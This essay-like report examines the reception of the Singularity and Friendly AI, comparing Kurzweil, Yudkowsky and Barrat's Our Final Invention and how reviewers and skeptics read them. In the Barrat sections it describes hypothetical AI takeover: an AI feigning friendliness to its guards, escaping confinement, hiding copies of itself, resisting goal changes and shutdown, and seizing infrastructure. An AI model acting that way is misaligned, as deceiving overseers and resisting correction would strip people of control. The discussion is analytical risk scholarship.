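The desire for comfort explains much less about support for the institute, whose supporters believed that AI would probably kill everyone unless somebody solved a very hard problem. Someone looking for consolation could have found it more easily in Kurzweil's writing. A frightening belief can still be flattering, since it may make the believer one of the few people able to save the world. Yudkowsky's grand claims about his own importance make this explanation worth considering, but it assumes that believers are motivated by status rather than fear of death.

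The theologians and scholars of religion who contributed to the 2019 symposium discussed fear as well as hope. According to Geraci and Robinson, the anthropologist Beth Singler argued there that anxiety lies behind both. She may be right about the psychology, but if both optimism and alarm about AI come from anxiety, finding anxiety behind one of them is no reason to favor the other.

### Whether a resemblance counts against a belief

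Supporters of the Singularity had heard the joke often enough to circulate a rebuttal called "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". They usually replied that a prediction is not false just because it resembles religion. One added that if the Singularity was a religion, it was the only one with a plausible mechanism of action.

A reader of The New Atlantis's reports on the 2009 Summit remarked that people there talked about the Singularity just as some Christians talk about the Rapture. The reporter largely agreed, but noted that transhumanists want to bring the event about themselves rather than leave it to God. This difference is important because it opens their plans to ordinary objections about engineering. Uploading is vulnerable to such objections because nobody knows how to read a mind out of a brain. The warning about badly chosen goals holds up better, because the example of the machine trained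 on smiles shows how the danger could arise.

A collection of observations is not enough without a mechanism to explain them. The 2019 symposium grew out of a conference on land that had belonged to the Panacea Society, a small religious group in Bedford, England, whose members believed the town was the site of the Garden of Eden. They posted free squares of linen to thousands of people around the world. Each recipient was to dip the linen in tap water, drink the water as a cure for illness, and report the results. The society built up a vast archive of letters, but its only explanation for a cure was that its leader had breathed on the linen.

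People can also have religious feelings about a machine without affecting how well it works. Geraci describes how Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered flowers when Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots. An engineer checking whether one of those robots was safe would still have had to inspect it, because the flowers were evidence only of how the workers felt about it.

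The argument is stronger if the critic ignores motives and counts predictions. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a new prediction deserves a low starting probability. This is a sound way to begin, but the count is less informative than it looks, because nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of human extinction. Failed promises of paradise are more informative, as are failed predictions of disasters that people would have survived. The historical record is therefore better evidence against Kurzweil than against Yudkowsky.

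Stross, whose comic novel had borrowed the phrase, took the comparison seriously in *dude you broke the future* (2018). "If it looks like a religion it's probably a religion," he said, and he gave up the Singularity as a way of explaining the world. His main reasons, though, were that he saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon and thought hardly anyone outside a few university departments wanted it. The second reason is less convincing now that large companies openly pursue general AI.

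Stross instead expected "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension", which would be no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. He meant this as an alternative to the Singularity, but it comes close to the first claim of Friendly AI, that a machine's motives need not resemble ours. The makers of a tool that improves itself in ways nobody understands would need to get its goals right.

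*About the “Singularity”* (The Kenyon Review, 2013) argued that it was a mistake to ask whether Kurzweil's idea was true, because prophecies are valuable for what they reveal about their makers' view of human beings. This approach works well for a vision of people becoming gods but much less well for a warning, since someone who hears that a bridge may collapse needs to know whether it will.

### What the comparison can establish

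The comparison is more useful as evidence about people. If believers gain hope or status from a belief, outsiders have reason to give less weight to their confidence and check their arguments more closely. The comparison also suggests what to look for in a group, such as rituals, forbidden topics and deference to a founder.

Some enthusiasts did behave like members of a church. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked people to message friends or strangers about the Singularity at 20:45 on the first day of every month, on the theory that greater awareness would make it happen sooner. Others in the movement complained about members who treated the Singularity as a retirement plan and an excuse to do little in the meantime.

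The best example from Yudkowsky's own circle is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong. He imagined a future AI that wants to do as much good as possible and therefore to exist as soon as possible. To encourage people to build it, the AI arranges to torture everyone who knew it might exist and did not help. Farrell compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet. Epstein called it "AI hell" and said Yudkowsky was "a kind of prophetic hero" to several groups of rationalists.

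Yudkowsky deleted the discussion and banned the topic, saying that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. In one way the ban supports the comparison with religion. The founder of a site devoted to rational argument suppressed an idea because it frightened his readers, much as a religious authority might. But the ban is also a reason not to treat the basilisk as the group's doctrine of hell, since the group's leader had forbidden anyone to discuss it. The case for Friendly AI does not depend on the basilisk either.

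Epstein also described Way of the Future, a church that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to a civil rights fund, and announced its return in 2023. Epstein expected readers to object that most people who talk this way are joking, and answered with Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who says that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon's example shows that a person can sincerely hold both beliefs, but not that researchers who worry about an AI's goals hold either.

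The institute's record is mixed by the same standard. Yudkowsky disowned his early work, which people do not usually do with a sacred text, but his critics say he is just as confident in the beliefs that replaced it.

### From a joke to a political charge

In 2023, Farrell used the comparison to make a political argument. He described two rival sects among AI engineers, one afraid of godlike machines and the other devoted to progress. His example of the second was the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists patron saints and contains the words "we believe" 113 times. Andreessen had himself called people worried about AI risk a "cult".

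Farrell complained mainly that this quarrel crowded out practical questions about communities, transparency and power. At the British government's AI summit that November, most such questions went to a side event called the AI Fringe. A reader commented below the essay that Yudkowsky's lack of schooling and his Harry Potter story had nothing to do with the validity of his work. Farrell's point about attention holds without those details, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If AI has a real chance of killing everyone, delegates are right to concentrate on that danger at a summit, even if they sound religious.

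In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) describes how his amusement at the Singularity turned to alarm. In 2008 he debated Kurzweil as the token sceptic at the Summit and called the Singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy in the Spectrum report. At the time he thought it was a harmless cult for technical people. By October 2025 it scared him, partly because ChatGPT had surprised him and partly because technology billionaires had allied themselves with President Trump.

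Horgan recommended *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker examines whether superintelligence, immortality and the colonisation of space are feasible or desirable. Horgan credited him with showing that the cult is a mutant form of capitalism, whose leaders want more territory and more life as well as more money. The accusation is now that these leaders use a hopeful story to justify their power, whereas Zorpette had accused believers of deceiving themselves because they were afraid to die.

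The new accusation fits people who are building superintelligence better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to stop them. Horgan did not separate the two in his column. Sam Altman had remarked that climate change would not be particularly difficult to address "once we have a really powerful superintelligence", and Horgan objected that AI was already making climate change worse because its data centres consume so much energy and water. He could also have objected, as Yudkowsky would, that a superintelligence able to repair the climate might not do so.

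## Extinction as the story: Barrat's Our Final Invention

James Barrat became interested in AI through Kurzweil. He made documentaries for channels such as National Geographic and PBS, and he interviewed Kurzweil in 2000, according to Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Barrat later wrote that he had been "drunk with AI's potential" before he began to doubt that the future would be happy. His doubts led to *Our Final Invention* (2013), which combines interviews with an argument that AI will probably destroy humanity unless people prepare for it.

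Friendly AI is a proposal for preventing AI from causing human extinction, so it fits naturally in *Our Final Invention*. Barrat explained the danger far better than Kurzweil had. But he doubted that the proposal could work, and most of his reviewers barely mentioned it.

### The Busy Child

Barrat opens *Our Final Invention* with a story about an AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It is rewriting its own program on a supercomputer about twice as fast as a human brain. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 per cent more intelligent. Its makers let it absorb a vast amount of material from the Internet and then disconnected it. It passes the human level, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

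These figures are consistent. A thousandfold increase at 3 per cent a time takes about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. The speed depends on every rewrite being as quick as the last. If each took 3 per cent longer than the one before, because the easy improvements had already been made, the same increase would take about nine months, giving the makers much more time to notice a problem.

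Friendliness first appears in the story as something the makers left out because the machine seemed harmless. They wonder whether it is "too late" to program it in, and Barrat thinks it probably is. A machine pursuing a goal would not let anyone alter its program unless it was sure the change would help it reach that goal. Only the machine could then add friendliness, which he considers unlikely.

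Barrat next asked readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner might promise them a cheese torte, longer lives, or protection from the cats, who are probably building a superintelligence of their own. He also listed "extreme friendliness" among the tactics a captive AI might use on its guards. Friendliness here means a pleasant manner, which a machine with any goal could adopt, whereas a few paragraphs earlier it meant a goal.

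After escaping, the machine hides copies of itself, seizes power and water systems, and uses self-copying nanotechnology to turn the Earth into material for its own purposes. The waste heat kills anyone who is left. Barrat made the nanobots an AI's tools, which supplied the AI scenario that Kurzweil's chapter lacked. His arithmetic is less careful than Kurzweil's. He says replicators that copy themselves every minute and a half would number 68 billion after ten hours, when they would reach that number in only 54 minutes, though the mistake doesn't affect his argument.

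Later in the chapter, Barrat dismissed Asimov's three laws because terms such as "injure" and "human" are too vague. He also said a robot would obey an order to put dimethylmercury in someone's shampoo if it did not know the substance was poisonous. "Are Asimov's laws all we've got?" he asked. This was an ideal place to describe Yudkowsky's alternative, but Barrat answered that the situation was "worse than that" and turned to armed drones. He had already called creating friendly AI "a big question and an even bigger task", without saying how anyone proposed to do it.

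### Why Barrat expected extinction

The Busy Child shows how a catastrophe could happen, but a reader also needs reasons to expect one. Barrat's argument has four premises:

1. People will probably build an AI with human-level intelligence, perhaps within a decade or two.
2. It will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than they are.
3. Almost any goal will give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources.
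4. Nobody will have an adequate safeguard ready.

Barrat based the first premise on growing computer power and the billions that companies and governments were spending. He thought the brain's complexity was "in the same ballpark" as that of the weather systems and nuclear explosions that supercomputers already modelled. Quicksilber's review of *Our Final Invention* (2014) objected that modelling something is different from reproducing it. This is true of weather, because a simulated storm produces no rain, but a program that simulates a good chess player does play good chess. Barrat's comparison is weak instead because nobody knew what a model of the brain would have to include.

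According to Berke, Barrat answered people who doubted his dates by arguing that even a small probability of human extinction deserves more urgent attention than a fairly certain but modest harm. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that extinction is likely.

The second premise is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, on which Barrat did some original reporting. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, describes his trip to Virginia to meet Good's friends shortly after Good died. Barrat noticed that people who quote Good's famous passage usually leave out its final condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

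Good's former assistant then gave Barrat an autobiographical note from 1998, in which Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Barrat concluded that he and Good "both believed the intelligence explosion wouldn't end well". The note is valuable to historians but limited as evidence, because Good had changed his mind about how countries would behave and offered no new reason to think that an explosion would occur.

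Barrat took the third premise from Stephen Omohundro, whose talk at the 2007 Summit had been reported by Bailey. In Omohundro's example, a chess-playing robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't win, and a reason to take more computers, because they would help it play better. Barrat carried this further in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*. He wrote that a machine with resources to spare might attack anything that could threaten it, even a thousand years later, and that "without explicit instructions otherwise" this would include people.

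The psychologist Gary Marcus (2013) discussed the book in The New Yorker on 24 October, in an article that the Oxford Martin School reproduced. He identified this premise as the possible "hole" in Barrat's argument, because the chess computer Deep Blue had never tried to acquire resources. But Deep Blue had no representation of itself as a machine that could be turned off, and Omohundro was talking about systems that can make plans about the world. Marcus still warned against complacency, because a machine's goals could change as it got smarter. Omohundro's argument does not require the goals to change, since his robot keeps the goal of winning at chess and pursues everything else as a means to it.

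The fourth premise is about the people building AI. Barrat reported that only a minority of those he spoke to had read anything by MIRI, Omohundro or similar researchers. Companies and armies were racing to develop it, and much of the American military's research was for weapons. Seth Baum, who reviewed *Our Final Invention* in Scientific American, also concluded from it that dangerous AI is easier to build than safe AI and so will probably come first.

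This premise differs from the other three because readers could make it false by doing the work. Barrat allows for this in the first chapter, where he calls extinction likely "if we do not begin preparing very, very carefully now". The condition is less visible later in the book. In *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, John (2016) collected a page of Barrat's gloomy remarks, including one that people will avoid an intelligence explosion only "by some fluke". John, a former Buddhist priest writing as a layman, called the book a "rhetorical tract". His selection exaggerates the gloom, as any such list would, but he was right that Barrat often wrote as if the matter were settled.

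### Friendly AI among the remedies

*Is Skynet Inevitable?*, Bailey's review in Reason, lists the safeguards that Barrat considered, including Friendly AI. People could keep the AI in a box, but Barrat thought it would talk its way out. They could merge with their machines, as Kurzweil hoped, but an independent AI would arrive first. They could abandon whole fields of research, as Bill Joy had suggested, but others would continue in secret. They could also build AIs in stages, proving each one safe before it helped design the next, or give them parts that expire by default. But proving an AI safe requires a definition of "safe", so the staged approach would still face much of the Friendly AI problem.

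Barrat explained well why the definition is difficult. An AI told to keep you safe might imprison you at home, and one told to make you happy might stimulate your brain's pleasure centres for ever. He wrote that to prevent this, the AI's makers would have to give it either "a very big library of preferred behaviors" or a completely reliable way to work out what people prefer. Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's attempt at a way to work out those preferences.

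But Barrat did not believe that good goals would last. According to John, he wrote on p. 100 that the idea of permanent safe goals that survive many rounds of self-improvement "just seems wishful".

Yudkowsky had certainly set a high standard. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called for techniques strong enough to preserve an AI's values through a billion successive changes to itself. Suppose that each change carried a separate one-in-a-million risk of corrupting those values. The chance of surviving a billion changes would be

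(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁹) ≈ *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is practically zero. With a risk of one in a billion it would be about 37 per cent, and it would reach 99.9 per cent only with a risk of one in a trillion. Testing could never establish such a low error rate, so Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee closer to a mathematical proof. A sensible outsider could easily think that nobody would produce one in time.

Even so, Barrat's verdict is in some tension with his opening story. The Busy Child protects its goal from its makers, and a friendly machine would have the same reason to protect its friendliness, as in Yudkowsky's example of the pill. Barrat used this motive to explain why bad goals persist but paid little attention to how it would also preserve good ones.

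He could have replied that accidents matter more for good goals. If a rewrite accidentally damages a harmful goal, the result is probably another harmful goal, but similar damage to a good goal might kill everybody. That is a reasonable defence of his pessimism. It means the difficulty lies in preventing mistakes, and a machine that wanted to keep its values would help prevent them.

Barrat also wrote that neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, can "never be truly and verifiably 'safe'" because nobody can predict their output. This does not follow, since programmers can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move even when it plays too well for them to predict its next one. Yudkowsky likewise wanted a guarantee about the standard an AI uses to choose its actions, rather than a prediction of their consequences. Barrat's remark does point towards the harder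 question of how anyone could find or install such a standard in a network that nobody understands.

Barrat's most hopeful passage adds to the confusion. He wrote that survival might depend on giving AI "something akin to consciousness and human understanding, even friendliness". Quicksilber replied that making AI more like us could make it more dangerous, since some experts, such as the inventor Jeff Hawkins, thought AI would be safe precisely because it lacked human desires. This is a fair reply to Barrat, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, which never required a machine to be conscious or to resemble a person.

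### Barrat's portrait of Yudkowsky

Barrat approached Yudkowsky gradually. In an extract published in Greater Kashmir as *Looking into the Future*, he hoped that talking to Michael Vassar would "smooth my final steps to Yudkowsky's front door". Vassar had an MBA and had co-founded a company that licensed music to film producers. He was considering working on the dangers of nanotechnology until he met Yudkowsky in 2003 and decided that AI was the more urgent threat.

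Parts of Barrat's portrait resemble the magazine profiles. He described Singularitarians as people either too clever and independent for a traditional education or too "addled" for most universities to invite. He also found it paradoxical that Yudkowsky put so much about himself online while keeping other details private. Peter McCluskey (2014), in his review of *Our Final Invention*, saw no paradox and thought Yudkowsky only wanted to limit other people's ability to distract him. McCluskey was also surprised to read that Yudkowsky had given up reading for pleasure, since Yudkowsky often mentioned fiction.

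But Barrat also let Yudkowsky correct him. On p. 62, in an exchange that John quotes, Yudkowsky told Barrat that he had a specific "so over that" emotion and was assuming a superintelligence would have it too. "That is anthropomorphism," he said. "AI does not work like you do." Readers learn an important part of Friendly AI from Barrat's own mistake, which is more memorable than a definition.

Barrat did not follow this lesson consistently. He wrote on p. 241 that a self-aware AI would find it "horrifying" to discover that it lived in a virtual world. The quotation marks may mean he didn't intend the word literally. But his narrative depends on readers putting themselves in the machine's place, as in the prison guarded by mice, and this encourages the habit he warned them about.

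### Barrat and Kurzweil compared

Barrat's book does much better than Kurzweil's chapter on the five claims that a faithful account of Friendly AI has to convey.

| Claim | What Barrat told his readers | Barrat | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's motives are a design choice, so it can do harm without malice | A superintelligence "won't have to hate us to destroy us", and will feel gratitude only if someone programs it in | Yes | No |
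| Rules and confinement are unreliable, so the machine must want the right outcome | The Busy Child escapes, Asimov's laws fail, and friendliness must be there from the start | Yes | First half only |
| Its goals must survive its own redesign | He reported this aim and called it wishful | Yes, but he doubted that it was possible | Yes |
| What to aim at is an unsolved problem | Simple requests for safety or happiness go wrong, and a full list of preferences would be enormous | Yes | Barely |
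| The work must come first, because a mistake may be beyond correction | An AI's attitude to people "should be solved first", and there will be "just one chance" | Yes | Second half only |

Barrat had a whole book instead of a page, and he could draw on later sources. His subject also helped, because he had to explain where a machine's motives would come from to show how it could kill everyone. Kurzweil could discuss AI's benefits for hundreds of pages without explaining its motives.

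Barrat rejected Kurzweil's hope that people would merge with their machines, but he shared Kurzweil's doubts about a technical solution. Although Barrat wanted more people to take the problem seriously, a reader who believed either writer would have had little reason to support Friendly AI research.

### What the reviewers passed on

Many people only read about the book, and they learned much less about Friendly AI than its readers did. Of the ten reviews and review essays compared here, only Bailey's told readers that Yudkowsky's institute was trying to make the first superintelligence friendly to humans. The count is this report's own and covers the reviews by Bailey, Baum, Berke, John, Marcus, McCluskey and Quicksilber, and those in Science News, Fourmilab and the Washington Examiner.

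Science News' review of *Our Final Invention* nearly reverses the idea of Friendly AI. The reviewer wrote that some people hesitate to admit the danger because they believe programmers can make a superintelligent computer "friendly". Readers would have taken friendliness for a complacent assumption. Yudkowsky had warned against the same complacency, and Barrat quoted him as saying that the "mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly" leads to catastrophe. Friendly AI meant the work of making an AI friendly, which people would neglect if they held that belief.

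In Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), a programmer who had started with punch cards in the 1960s summarised the danger at length, including Yudkowsky's line about atoms, but mentioned no remedy. Although he admitted to an "almost visceral" scepticism about AI, he found it hard to see why an intelligence explosion would not follow if people built a machine of human ability. He spotted a few "goofs", such as "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", but thought none of them damaged the argument.

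James C. Banks, in the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. Machine*, understood the first claim very well. He wrote that the problem with machines is "not that they are broadly malignant but that they are ...". He doubted that machines could ever be fully intelligent, because a machine would know to avoid a hot oven only as far as a human had told it to. This is less reassuring than he supposed, because Friendly AI's supporters feared a machine that avoids only what people remembered to mention.

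Other reviewers made the AI sound more hostile than Barrat had. Berke called it "a killing machine", though she added that it might destroy the planet's resources unwittingly. Bailey organised his review around Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and wrote that Barrat thought something like it "practically inevitable". But Barrat had named Skynet in his first chapter as an example of the anthropomorphic fallacy. Bailey's comparison was partly justified, because Barrat did argue that a machine might attack people to protect itself, much as Skynet does. Bailey also explained that such a machine could destroy people for their atoms without hating them.

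Marcus rightly asked how to instil values in machines and how to negotiate with them if their values differ from ours, but he did not tell readers that anyone was working on this. He concluded that nobody knew what risks lay ahead but that "Barrat is right to ask". This was considerable support from someone who expected human-level AI to take at least twice as long as Kurzweil predicted.

Baum gave the clearest criticism of the book's treatment of remedies, calling it a regrettable omission that "only about half a chapter" covered what anyone could do. He divided the options into designing safe AI, which he considered a massive philosophical and technical challenge, and preventing people from building dangerous AI. He suggested that prevention start with a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares at great speed. He also welcomed the book as an answer to Kurzweil's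 "dangerously optimistic" tone. Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, so his criticism carries more weight than his praise.

Muehlhauser, as the head of MIRI, had even more reason to like the book, since few AI builders had heard of his organisation and a sympathetic book could help it. In an endorsement reproduced by Boost Insights, a site of the publisher Hachette, he called it the best book yet written on "the most important problem of the twenty-first century". His praise suggests that MIRI was happy with Barrat's warning, even though Barrat had called MIRI's central aim wishful.

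### McCluskey's complaint about the experts

McCluskey thought the book organised Yudkowsky's ideas slightly better than Yudkowsky did but presented them less rigorously. His main complaint was that Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about why people who claim to be AI experts disagree. He expected the book to do little for readers who already had opinions.

In McCluskey's experience, critics who ignore one part of Yudkowsky's argument have often considered and rejected another part, and decided that the rest makes no difference. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, for example, may see no point in discussing safeguards against one. Barrat could easily have mistaken that person's silence for a refusal to think.

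Barrat did report some disagreement. He interviewed Kurzweil and printed Peter Norvig's denial that Google had a project to build general AI. He wrote of a "vigorous debate" over whether AI modelled on the human brain would solve problems or create them. Near the end of the book, he acknowledged that some people, including scientists, found dangerous AI so implausible that they did not want to discuss it. He allowed that people might dismiss the subject out of informed belief, as well as apathy or laziness.

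That admission supports McCluskey, because Barrat could have set out and answered the reasons behind an informed belief. He handled Norvig no better, insisting that Google must have such a project because it would find general AI desirable. McCluskey drew the more natural conclusion that Google did not yet think it had the skill. Google soon bought DeepMind, so Barrat was right about the company's ambitions, but he had not given good evidence for a secret project.

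The complaint is most serious about speed. McCluskey thought the book's weakest claim was that an AI might become superintelligent in hours, and said that a large fraction of people who had worked on general AI found this too improbable to deserve much attention. Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider, and he neglected the case in which an AI takes years to surpass people.

McCluskey asked whether someone who sees only a 1 per cent chance that the first general AI will conquer the world should worry about it. Barrat had a good answer in his argument about small probabilities of enormous harm, which would have appealed to many sceptics who rejected his forecast. But he spent most of his effort arguing that disaster was likely.

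McCluskey also wanted more on whether a machine would follow the literal wording of its goal or work out what its makers meant. A machine told to produce checkmate might turn the planet into computers to be sure of winning. Its makers could instead tell it to satisfy a human arbiter. That goal is much harder to express in code, but software clever enough to take over the world might well understand it. Yudkowsky would answer that understanding what people meant is different from wanting to do it. McCluskey also asked the optimists how the machine would handle such a goal *before* it was clever enough to understand it, a question that many of Barrat's interviewees could have tried to answer.

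### The reissue and the 2025 book

A reissue came out ten years after the original with what Quercus Books calls "an urgent new preface". In its description, the publisher credits Barrat with predicting much of the intelligence explosion "now ripping through our culture" and asks whether people can coexist with more intelligent beings, but does not mention Friendly AI or any other remedy. The publisher also repeats the original publicity's line that AI will have "survival drives much like our own", although Barrat wrote in the first chapter that a superintelligence "won't have humanlike motives".

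Barrat returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything* (2025). According to Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, he warns that people could be "sleepwalking" into a future where machines rapidly outpace them and humans no longer make the decisions.

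## What skeptics were rejecting, and where they had met it

John Horgan wrote in 2016, introducing a written interview with Yudkowsky, that their 2008 interview on the video site Bloggingheads.tv "didn't go well, because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil. Other skeptics may have made the same mistake without noticing. If most did, popular coverage would explain much of the scientific resistance to Friendly AI, because they would have rejected Kurzweil's forecasts and believed they had rejected Yudkowsky's argument. Horgan's admission establishes only one such case, and finding others means checking what each skeptic was responding to and which claim they denied.

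### Three explanations

Skeptics could have reached their view in at least three ways, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What a skeptic would cite | What they would attack | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| They met the idea through popular accounts | Kurzweil, the news, films | Dates, immortality, robot rebellions | Learning what Friendly AI means |
| They read the originals and disagreed | Texts by Yudkowsky or his institute | A step in the argument about goals or self-improvement | A better argument for that step |
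| Failed promises in AI had made them wary | Their own experience of research | The idea that such capable machines are anywhere near | AI starting to work |

The explanations can overlap. A researcher who has heard too many promises about AI has little reason to read Yudkowsky's long technical texts, and may know of them only from a newspaper. The field had a history of disappointment. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found that concern in the New York Times about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988, early in the slump known as the AI winter.

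### Skeptics who were answering Kurzweil

By 2016 Horgan knew that Yudkowsky was "no one's follower", and he asked Yudkowsky how his vision of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could use Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when AI would arrive, because AI is a software problem. He also did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging people with machines. He compared this to putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse. Nobody could begin to do that until a century after the first cars, he said, and a car would still be faster. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress keeps accelerating.

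The difference that matters most for Friendly AI, near the end of his list, was his claim that good outcomes would take hard work. He said it was false to tell people that they were heading for wonderful times by default. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

The correction did not persuade Horgan. He introduced Yudkowsky as one of the smart people who believe things he found "preposterous", alongside the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. He also repeated his old charge that the Singularity was an escapist fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and asked why he was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. He argued that whether a self-improving AI would improve rapidly or stall depends on facts about algorithms,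 and that some people will be escapist in either case.

Yudkowsky offered some evidence about those facts. He said investment in computer chess had not brought diminishing returns once programs passed the best players, as it should have if human intelligence were close to a ceiling. He also said our ancestors had not needed brains enormously larger than those of chimpanzees to become much cleverer. These are good reasons to think nothing special happens at the human level. They are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which a mind redesigns itself, because people improved the chess programs and natural selection improved the brains.

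He also told Horgan that his institute's work would be unnecessary if there were no intelligence explosion and no superintelligence, if the methods engineers develop for controlling weak AIs carried over well to very strong ones, or if every sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be moral. A skeptic who could establish any of these would have a real answer to Friendly AI, and none of them concerns immortality or the year 2045.

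Horgan's case therefore supports the first explanation only in part. He mistook Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil, but he stayed skeptical after he knew better. He had also debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, so he did not depend on reporters for his picture of the Singularity. He grew alarmed in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had surprised him, and AI that works should sway someone whom earlier promises had made wary.

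Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, also started from Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) wrote that he had read *The Singularity Is Near* the week before and found its author a humane idealist. He agreed that ending disease and death would be good, but he rejected Kurzweil's timetable. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

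His reasons came from his own work. Theorists learn to respond to a hopeless question by looking for an easier one that must be answered first, and he thought AI had plenty of those. He had also tried to build an AI when he was twelve, a program that would learn from experience, pass for human in conversation and obey Asimov's laws. He finished the user interface and the code for splitting up sentences, but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question.

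Aaronson also doubted that future AIs would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. He argued that past a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, only faster or slower, so people could in principle follow a superior mind by replaying its thoughts in slow motion. This may be right, but it offers little protection, because a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than ours does a year's thinking in about 53 minutes, and anyone studying the replay would be far too late to intervene.

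He could have answered Yudkowsky, since he mentioned in the same post that he had been reading Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky was then publishing, for two years. Yet he said almost nothing about what goals a machine might have. He wrote that if machines of originality, humour and wit quickly made people obsolete, he would "salute our new overlords". He did not consider a machine that lacks those qualities but still displaces people, or one that is witty only because wit serves its goals. His case shows that a skeptic may name a popular book because everybody knows that version, even if he has met others.

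Yudkowsky replied in the comments, recommending his chapter on global risk and his essay on the three schools. He argued that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. Flight, he said, had looked fifty years off or impossible a century before it was achieved, and it still looked that way five years before. This is a good answer to someone confident that AI is millennia away, but Aaronson had not been very confident. Aaronson's better reason for staying out of the subject was that there was little worth saying yet, and other people were already saying it well. He found "nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives" to it, as others should arguably devote theirs to asteroids.

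Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who writes mathbabe, came to the subject through a New York Times interview with Kurzweil, which she read a few days before her January 2013 post. She wrote that the Singularity Institute expected superintelligent, self-aware computers to bring "a very special moment for some parts of humanity". Her description is much closer to what Kurzweil hoped for than to what the institute feared.

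Besides newspapers, she quoted an essay in which Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, advised most people to help by donating to organisations "working to solve these problems". She used it to show the group's elitism and did not tell her readers what the problems were. Her other quotation came from Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity. So she had read at least part of an original text, but she read it with her own question in mind and did not tell her readers about the argument about goals.

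O'Neil's commenters supplied it the same afternoon. One, called Patrick, distinguished Kurzweil, Vinge and Muehlhauser much as Yudkowsky had distinguished his three schools, while conceding that they were "people who all sound the same to an outsider". He explained that Muehlhauser feared a disaster if the first superintelligent mind had the wrong goals. Another commenter considered the LessWrong community a cult but objected that O'Neil had misrepresented its aim, which was to make a self-improving AI do what people actually want.

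Her main worry was about power, and these corrections did not address it. She asked what would happen if people who believed in a Singularity also controlled a company like Google, and wrote that whether the Singularity ever happened was irrelevant to her. A reader can share that worry and still accept every claim made by proponents of Friendly AI.

### Skeptics who thought it was too early

Before Kurzweil's book was published, *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) reported the reaction of Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, to the question of friendliness itself. Halevy was "not concerned at all" and said the challenges in making a system even reasonably intelligent were so enormous that friendliness would be "relatively easy to solve".

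Halevy replied that AI was a long way off and that friendliness would be easy. The first claim is compatible with Friendly AI. Yudkowsky told McCullagh that if AI took another fifty years, people would have fifty years to plan. The second claim contradicts Yudkowsky, but it does not follow from the first. A nuclear reactor is very hard to build, but that does not make its waste easy to dispose of. Halevy may have meant that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to build it will also know how to direct it. That would have been a serious argument in 2001, when many people expected to write an AI's knowledge by hand. It is weaker for systems that learn from examples in ways their makers cannot follow.

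McCullagh also quoted a well-known researcher, whom he did not name, as saying, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." McCullagh presented this as a response to Yudkowsky's text, though the researcher can hardly have had time to read much of it. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) protested that the institute had never pretended to have code and was begging for money to write some. He said he understood people who advised him to start programming, but not those who were angry that he hadn't.

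The demand for code sounds like something a researcher learns from working in a field with a bad record. McCullagh himself remarked that AI had seemed a decade or less away for forty years. But one scornful sentence is weak evidence of why anyone demanded code.

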